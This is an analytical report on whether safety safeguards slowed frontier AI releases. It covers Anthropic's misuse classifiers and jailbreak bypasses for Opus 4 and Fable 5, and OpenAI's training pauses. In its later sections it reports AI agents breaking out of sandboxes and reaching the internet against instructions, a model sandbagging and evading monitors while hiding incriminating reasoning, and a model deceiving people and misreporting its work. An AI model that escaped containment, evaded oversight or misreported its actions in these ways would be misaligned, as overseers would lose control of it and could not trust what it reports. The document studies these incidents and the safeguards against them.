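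When someone found a jailbreak, Anthropic could have a language model write many variations on it and train a new classifier on those. In a test on past attacks, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and the checks another hour or two, though deploying the new classifier could take days. Retraining also raised the share of harmless questions blocked in a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from the classifiers, and Anthropic vetted applicants by hand.

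Anthropic did not intend these measures to stop harms unrelated to weapons of mass destruction, jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or requests for single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was not trying to block every biological weapon that could kill people without causing a pandemic. Anthropic's experts thought that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and the company designed its defences around that, so protection was weaker against an attacker who needed only a little help.

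The policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic saw no way to quantify this, so it interpreted the requirement as identifying the most likely routes to a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way. It expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than 10–20% of days.

That may seem surprisingly often for a safeguard against mass death. A gap that closes within days is not much use to an attacker who needs months of help, but it is useful to one who can get a workable plan in one long session. Anthropic conceded that its policy could be read more strictly, but rejected that reading because it judged the burden to be out of proportion to the benefits. Safeguards that met the stricter reading would presumably have taken longer to build, and might have been impossible. The date the safeguards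 counted as ready therefore depended partly on the engineers' progress and partly on how Anthropic chose to read its own standard.

### Guarding the weights

ASL-3 also required better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic added more than 100 new security controls. Any employee who wanted access to the weights now had to use a physical security key and give a reason, in addition to getting a second person's approval, which Anthropic's 2024 plans had called for. Company computers would run only approved programs. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that copying them under such a limit takes a long time, which gives the security team a better chance of noticing a theft. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary and hoped to tighten them over time.

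The standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It did not cover attacks by governments that target Anthropic specifically, or by about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope eight days before the release. At launch, 5.2% of employees worked on security or related jobs, just above the low end of the 5 to 10% the policy expected.

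Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, late classifiers could delay only a public release, but delays in this security work could also hold up the development of the next model. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic didn't have it, Anthropic promised to pause the training of any model that was at least as capable. Once the security was in place, training could continue even if the classifiers weren't finished.

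### Safeguards in place of proof

Waiting for better evidence about Opus 4 would have meant waiting for a trial like the one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). That trial began on 26 June 2025, five weeks after the release, and lasted eight weeks. Its 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

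In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% in the group without it. The researchers had expected 40% and 19%. This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When the researchers pooled results from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish.

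Hong and colleagues published these results in February 2026, almost nine months after the release. Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Opus 4.1, before the participants left the laboratory. Also in February, Anthropic wrote that it was still in a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results had not settled the matter.

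A company that had to prove Opus 4 harmless before releasing it would therefore have waited at least nine months, and possibly forever. The ASL-3 safeguards made the release possible in the sense that they let Anthropic meet its own rule without establishing whether the model could help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic instead had to establish that its safeguards were good enough, which it did to its own satisfaction before the launch.

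The safeguards made the release possible only because the policy put the burden of proof on the company. If the policy had required ASL-3 only for models shown to be dangerous, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 under ASL-2, perhaps sooner, because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The new safeguards would then not have sped up the release, and the public would have had the same model with less protection. Whether one sees the classifiers as allowing the release of a possibly dangerous model or as a precaution against an unconfirmed danger depends largely on which rule one thinks Anthropic would otherwise have followed.

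A lab that can release a model with safeguards, without first proving that the model doesn't need them, has less reason to find out how dangerous it is. Anthropic did promise to keep studying Opus 4, and it had a commercial motive to do so, because it could drop the extra protections if the model turned out not to need them. The policy also still required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and the company concluded that it didn't. The safeguards therefore let Anthropic put off determining whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, as long as it could rule out the need for ASL-4.

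Evidence that the safeguards worked was also limited. In one test, Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model and a jailbreak developed by an expert. The group with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans than the other two groups, which did about equally well. This suggests that the jailbreak damaged the model's answers too much for them to help, but a test with groups of eight could easily miss a moderate effect, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might do less damage.

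The unguarded model's success in this test also makes it harder to treat the later laboratory trial as proof that Opus 4 was safe. AI clearly improved written plans, but it is unclear whether it helped people carry out the work. Anthropic seems to have been genuinely uncertain in May 2025, and a policy of treating the model as dangerous was a reasonable response.

### Did the model come out sooner?

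Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, and Anthropic argued that its policy gave it a financial reason to finish safeguards on time, because it could lose customers if it had to hold back a model. "We really don't want to impact customers", Kaplan told Perrigo earlier in May, while Anthropic was still finalising the measures. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had wanted the policy to make safeguards a requirement for training and launching models, and that the policy had led it to build stronger safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its policy worked, but these accounts fit what it did.

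They do not show whether Opus 4 was ever finished and waiting to launch. Perhaps the model was ready in early May and the launch waited for the classifiers. Or the classifiers may have been ready first, while other teams were still testing the model and preparing the product. The last-minute work on safeguards that Perrigo mentions fits the first possibility slightly better, but people tend to use all the time they have before a deadline, so some last-minute work would be likely either way. Settling the question would require knowing when Opus 4 was otherwise ready to launch and when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the safeguards. Those dates are in Anthropic's internal schedules.

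The safeguards programme as a whole quite likely avoided a long delay because it started early, assuming Anthropic would have kept to its rule. Anthropic was planning these classifiers by October 2024, published its research on them in January 2025 and committed to using them for the next top model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it had begun only when Opus 4's test results came in, it would probably have needed months to turn a prototype that refused 44% of traffic into a usable product, run a bug bounty on it and install over 100 security controls before releasing the finished model. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the final weeks of work changed the release date at all.

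Even under the rule, late classifiers would not necessarily have delayed the release. If ASL-3 was not ready, the policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic's listed options included blocking the model's responses and switching to a less capable model for a particular subject, and it expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model altogether. It could have released Opus 4 on 22 May with a crude filter that refused most questions about biology. Programmers would hardly have noticed the filter, but it would have made the product much worse for biologists. In that case, the benefit of the better classifiers was that biologists could use the model from the first day.

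## Did new classifiers make it possible to release Claude Fable 5?

A year after Opus 4, Anthropic did launch a model with a filter about that crude. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost every question about biology, and Anthropic said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. Fable 5 also gives better evidence on timing than Opus 4 does, because two months before its release Anthropic had publicly withheld a similar model and said any wider release would depend on safeguards it had not yet built.

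### Fifty organisations in April

The model it withheld was Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, the company had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering, and it also worked out how to exploit many of them. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic said it had decided against a general release because of this "large increase in capabilities".

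Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview to vetted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. They were eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers got similar models.

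Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it wanted to eventually offer models of that class widely. It said this would require better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous Opus model.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Its misuse thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the main worry about Mythos Preview was cyberattacks. With ASL-3 protections against misuse for those weapons, Anthropic could apparently have sold the model to the public in April without breaking its policy. The condition for release was therefore a public statement of intent, and Anthropic would judge for itself when the condition was met.

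### What went on sale on 9 June

In June, Anthropic launched one new model in two versions. It released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Earlier that month, Anthropic had expanded Glasswing to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

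Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a biologist would see the switch constantly while a programmer might never see it.

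When the classifier flags a harmless question by mistake, passing it to another model inconveniences the user less than refusing it would. The user still gets an answer, from the model that had been Anthropic's best on general sale until that day. This probably allowed Anthropic to block more requests than customers would otherwise have tolerated.

Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5's classifier a much wider "safety margin" than in any earlier launch, so it blocked more requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin as a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. A wide margin catches more dangerous requests. It also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, because somebody who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the harmless requests in the margin.

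The tests before launch went well, with one exception. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, though testers had spent longer on Anthropic's earlier research systems. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway, arguing that nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks and that the aim is to make them so slow and laborious that they can be caught.

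### Did the launch wait for the classifiers?

Anthropic wrote that it had been improving the safeguards for months and that they were now "robust enough for a general release". Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". These statements alone are not strong evidence, because any company would want customers to believe this about a model it had called dangerous in April. But they do match the condition for release that Anthropic had described before it had a launch to promote.

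Anthropic's staffing decisions are stronger evidence. In the month before launch, it moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards against cyber misuse. It probably would not have taken those people off their other work unless it thought that a delay in the safeguards would delay the launch.

If Anthropic had already fixed the launch for early June, though, the extra people would have improved the safeguards without bringing the launch forward. A week before launch, Anthropic was saying publicly that it was working as quickly as possible to release such a model with "highly robust safeguards", according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. That sounds as if the date depended on progress, but a company with a fixed date might say the same.

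The best evidence is that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards to release Fable sooner. It wrote at launch that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In August, Anthropic estimated in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting until the safeguards were much better would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". That looks about right, since the more precise biology classifier arrived on 7 August, about eight weeks after the launch, and the model was off the market for nearly three of those weeks.

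Anthropic saved those weeks and launched sooner by accepting a crude biology classifier instead of waiting for a good one. A classifier that blocks nearly everything about biology takes safeguards engineers much less work to build than one that can distinguish a question about a blood test from a question about a virus.

Anthropic could not do the same with cybersecurity. Fable 5's main selling point was software engineering, and many ordinary programming requests, such as finding out why a program crashes, resemble security work. A classifier that blocked all such requests would have ruined the product for its most likely customers. Anthropic had to separate programming from hacking well enough that programmers would tolerate the result, and it also doubled its staff in this area. If engineers' work brought the June launch forward at all, it was most likely this work.

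### Capacity, competition and Washington

Some people doubted from the start that safety was the reason for restricting Mythos. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported in May that sceptics suspected Anthropic couldn't handle the demand. A draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally exposed gave them some grounds. It described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, according to Fortune (2026), which revealed the model's existence in March. The Information quoted the same draft as saying that Anthropic would have to make Mythos "much more efficient before any general release".

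The White House had similar doubts. In April it opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, citing both security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reported that David Sacks, who advised the president on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But the spokesperson was talking about adding dozens of organisations, which would take far less compute than serving the public.

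Capacity clearly mattered in June. Mythos Preview had cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost 60% less, at $10 and $50, so Anthropic had probably made the new model much cheaper to run. Even so, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge subscribers separately after that until it had enough capacity.

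But a shortage of computing power alone doesn't explain how Anthropic designed the launch. A company short of capacity can raise prices or set quotas, and Anthropic did set quotas. A shortage gives it no reason to turn away biologists in particular, or to build classifiers that annoy security researchers. Fewer than one session in twenty triggers those classifiers, so they would do little to relieve a shortage. Anthropic needed both a model it could afford to serve and safeguards it was willing to rely on, and the launch date depended on whichever came later.

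The new model may have been finished later than the classifiers. In June, Anthropic released a newer model rather than Mythos Preview with classifiers added, and it gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners on the same day. The partners did not need the cybersecurity classifiers, so if the new model had been waiting only for those, Anthropic could have given them the cheaper upgrade weeks earlier. Perhaps it preferred a joint launch, or perhaps the model was not ready much before June. In either case, missing safeguards could have delayed public access after April by at most nine weeks, the time between the Glasswing announcement and the release of Fable 5, and the actual delay may have been much shorter.

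Competition also pushed Anthropic to launch. Chris Boehm, a technology chief at the security company Zero Networks, told Help Net Security that the release was partly "competitive, plain and simple", because being first to market matters. Nolan noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. These pressures explain why the company was in a hurry, but they were just as strong in April, when it held Mythos Preview back. Boehm thought the hard part had been getting the capability to customers "at scale without it being reckless", which is largely a matter of safeguards. Competition makes safeguards work more valuable to a lab that needs safeguards before it can launch, but it also gives the lab a reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough.

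It is less clear how much relations with the government affected the June date. Anthropic launched the model a week after the president's executive order on early government access to powerful models, and it had been working with officials for weeks while they developed the order. The company may have wanted to see the order before launching. But the administration evidently did not consider the matter settled, because it intervened three days after the release.

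### Nineteen days off the market

On Friday 12 June, the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to Politico, as cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

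The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon who found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models already on sale found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass reached only into the safety margin and exposed nothing unique to a Mythos-class model.

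Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging, where Anthropic had the most reason to avoid them. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

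Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

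The new classifier was probably necessary for Fable 5's release, but nobody outside the talks can separate its effect from that of the promises. The treatment of Mythos 5 suggests that officials cared about more than classifiers. On 26 June, four days before they cleared Fable 5, they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove puts the number at over 100, including federal agencies. These organisations got the more dangerous version, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The government relied on knowing who the users were, as Anthropic had in April.

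If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the new classifier did more to get Fable 5 back on sale than to protect people from attacks. The government may have judged the danger differently, or worried about what a better version of the bypass could do. Either way, having engineers who could train and test a replacement classifier within about two weeks quite likely shortened the interruption. This, although done to meet a government requirement, is probably the episode's clearest example of safeguards work speeding up deployment.

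The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon bypass would presumably score low on the first criterion. A government could still order a withdrawal if there were a common scale, but a lab would have a better idea beforehand of which flaws might lead to one.

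### Who could use Mythos

About 50 organisations outside Anthropic got Mythos Preview through trusted access in April, before the new classifiers existed, and about 200 had access by June. The classifiers therefore determined only when everyone else got a model of this class.

That is still a large effect. Boehm thought that a capability that only 200 organisations have "barely moves the needle" for the industry, and that defenders gain when all of them can check their own code. At first, Fable 5 did not let them do this, because its classifiers blocked searches for security flaws as well as attacks. The model the public got in June was better than its predecessors at programming, office work and much of science, but no better than Opus 4.8 at the tasks that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

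Vetting is also slow. When Fable 5 came out, Penn had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme, but its newest Mythos model was still available only to American organisations. In October, it opened an expanded programme for security professionals, with three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into it. Someone has to examine each applicant to these programmes, whereas a classifier can work for millions of customers without anyone checking who they are. As its classifiers improved, Anthropic could reduce the number of people who needed an exemption.

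### How Anthropic narrowed the blocks

Anthropic spent the rest of the year reducing the false positives it had accepted in June. For the August update to the biology safeguards, it consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests redirected from Fable to another model fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable about symptoms and laboratory results, and doctors could use it for more of their clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, so professional researchers could not rely on Fable.

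The next version, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that cybersecurity safeguards interrupted users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, around 60% less often per session. This was partly because the classifiers became better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, and partly because Anthropic began letting the public use Fable to find security flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic did not publish how much each change contributed.

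| Date | Cybersecurity requests | Biology requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, Fable 5 | Blocks attacks and the search for flaws, with a wide safety margin | Blocks almost everything |
| 1 July, Fable 5 returns | New classifier, with more false positives in coding | No announced change |
| 7 August, update | No announced change | About 85% fewer fallbacks; research still blocked |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interruptions; search for flaws allowed | August safeguards kept |
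| 9 November, Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer blocks than 5.1 | About 40% fewer blocks than 5.1 |

Multiplied together, these reductions imply that Fable 5.2 would interrupt cybersecurity work roughly 16% as often as Fable 5 did in the summer, and biology work roughly 9% as often as Fable 5 did at launch. Anthropic took the measurements on different products and at different times, so the true totals could be somewhat different, but interruptions clearly fell in both fields.

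Customers had pressed for this. The founder of an AI routing company told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. The early launch had therefore frustrated some of Anthropic's customers, and safeguards engineers spent the summer regaining their goodwill. This part of their work came too late to affect the launch date, but it made the model useful to more people.

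Anthropic relaxed another safeguard before its replacement was ready. In June it had begun keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Business customers objected, so Anthropic developed a system that would store the data on their own cloud infrastructure instead. The system was due to arrive in stages from the autumn, but from 1 September until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data kept. Anthropic evidently treated the classifiers as a firmer condition for release than data retention.

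According to Anthropic's system card, the company kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than Fable 5, and its cybersecurity classifiers were still more likely to fire than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Greater capability can offset part of the improvement in safeguards, because the same classifier mistake could do more harm.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that it had about 55% fewer blocks overall than 5.1 and that, by Anthropic's account, its safeguards were just as robust. It still refused penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and most biology research, and passed those requests to Opus models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)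 repeats the reasoning from June that strong safeguards are what allow the company to offer Fable to all users.

Mythos 5.1 did not reach the next biological risk level in Anthropic's policy, so the company could keep the protections it had built for Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 came 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came ten weeks after that. Anthropic did not announce a wait for a missing safeguard in either case. The June classifiers also prevented delays to these later models, if Anthropic would otherwise have held them back.

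## When have safety requirements slowed or stopped a model?

While Anthropic was narrowing the blocks on Fable, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models several times, citing safety. The stops affected training and internal use as well as public release. They are the best evidence so far that safety requirements can hold a frontier lab back, and OpenAI has published a good deal about how they ended.

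An early case involved an OpenAI model that only employees could use. The company had trained it to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, a public site for code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it ran, and then posted the results on GitHub.

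After several such incidents, OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to the model. Engineers turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When they replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before publishing the account on 20 July, but did not say how long the interruption had lasted. The new safeguards ended this delay, which affected only internal use.

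### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke out of it and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran the isolated environments used in training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored code execution in a safer form fairly quickly, and staff then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could resume.

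OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI concluded only on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's cyber abilities, the level at which its framework can require a halt to development. So the pause seems to have begun because of the break-in, before anyone had found that a model might have crossed that threshold.

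The finding on Astra led to more restrictions, and a significant amount of internal work with the model was still on hold on 18 August because it did not yet meet them. Staff moved safety and alignment research to the more secure environments first. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training and testing to see how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The run started on 28 August. OpenAI has not published when the run would otherwise have started, but if that was 20 July, the delay was 39 days. On 1 September, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

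OpenAI paused while its main competitor, Anthropic, carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, so slower releases could have been expensive. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since cited the pause as a choice that put it at a competitive disadvantage, made without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

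Research at OpenAI as a whole may not have slowed much, however. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to OpenAI figures published by Help Net Security. OpenAI linked the rise to greater use of its coding agents and more available computing power. This average is a poor measure of the paused work, because researchers who could not run anything would presumably not be counted. But it suggests that OpenAI stopped its riskiest training and continued much of its other research. Some of the computing power that the paused runs would have used may have gone to other experiments.

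### What the new rules cost

OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The network controls, for example, have to stop an intruder who takes over one service from reaching the internet or other internal networks. Engineers also had to remove shared services that might be vulnerable and reduce the number of standing permissions.

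Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It has since extended the monitoring to other training and testing in which its strongest models use tools, and to any use of tools by Astra. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token. If they detect a possible problem, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and the full record of its actions.

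OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% of the computing power used for the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output. In reinforcement learning, the model first attempts tasks, which is inference, and the training software then adjusts the weights according to the results. The monitoring cost applies only to the inference, so if s is inference's share of a run's computing, then

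extra computing for the run = 0.2 × s

If s is 80%, the run needs 16% more computing, so one that would have taken 30 days takes almost 35 on the same machines. This delay is shorter than a two-week pause, but it recurs with every run. OpenAI also monitors customers' use of tools with Astra, "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

Monitoring may come to need less computing power, as Anthropic's misuse classifiers did. If OpenAI's engineers achieved a similar reduction, they would free computing power for training more capable models. This would speed up development as well as release, provided that OpenAI would otherwise have kept running the more demanding monitoring rather than monitored less.

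It is harder to estimate how much the new alignment requirements slow development. OpenAI now wants stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and it applies its alignment techniques at more stages. These techniques include training models to be honest about what they have done and rewarding them less for exploiting flaws in a task. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration.

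### Astra's release

OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. A limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use the model's strongest cyber abilities.

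OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its warning of 7 August, so the warning delayed the release by at most 27 days. The delay was probably shorter, since OpenAI described Astra at the time as an upcoming model and may not have been ready to launch it. The earlier pause in training may have added to the delay. OpenAI says only that it "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections.

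Some of that work went into the model itself. In tests based on the July incident, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programming work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

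OpenAI also added a monitor for customers' tasks, which stops the model if it seems to be exceeding its authority. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review the action and continue, but for developers who build the model into their own products, the task stops. OpenAI expected these checks to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wanted. Like Anthropic in June, it accepted a more annoying product in order to launch earlier.

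Other results were less reassuring. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

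OpenAI disclosed the problem with monitoring and released the model anyway, because Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall than its predecessor in the company's tests. The Critical rating delayed Astra only briefly and limited who could use its most dangerous abilities.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got limited internet access through a gap in the network controls. OpenAI had been tightening those controls since the July incident to prevent such access. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

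OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. It promised to continue the pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the agent's actions.

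OpenAI tested the repairs by having teams of agents try to break out of their own environments. The agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, which let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. Engineers fixed these problems and cut the training environment off from the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

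Together, the two pauses stopped reinforcement learning on OpenAI's leading models for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. Losing roughly a third of that time is a substantial restraint for a company competing with other labs. The second pause also shows that the repairs made during the first were incomplete. OpenAI had judged its new controls sufficient to restart its largest run, but an agent found a way around them within a month. The extra monitoring did at least alert staff within minutes.

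### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the September incident.

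Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which means giving up before finishing a difficult task. But Jain said it is hard to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within the limits its user has set. Much of what made GPT-6.1 more useful may therefore also have made it less safe.

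A software company might withhold an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work simply because it is a bad product, which makes this case somewhat weaker evidence of restraint for safety's sake. But OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it would normally present new products, so it evidently took the results seriously enough to accept some embarrassment.

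The problem with GPT-6.1 was the model's own behavior, so better classifiers or security would not have fixed it. OpenAI planned to find the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model for later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 at some point in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers got an upgrade 17 to 47 days later than planned.

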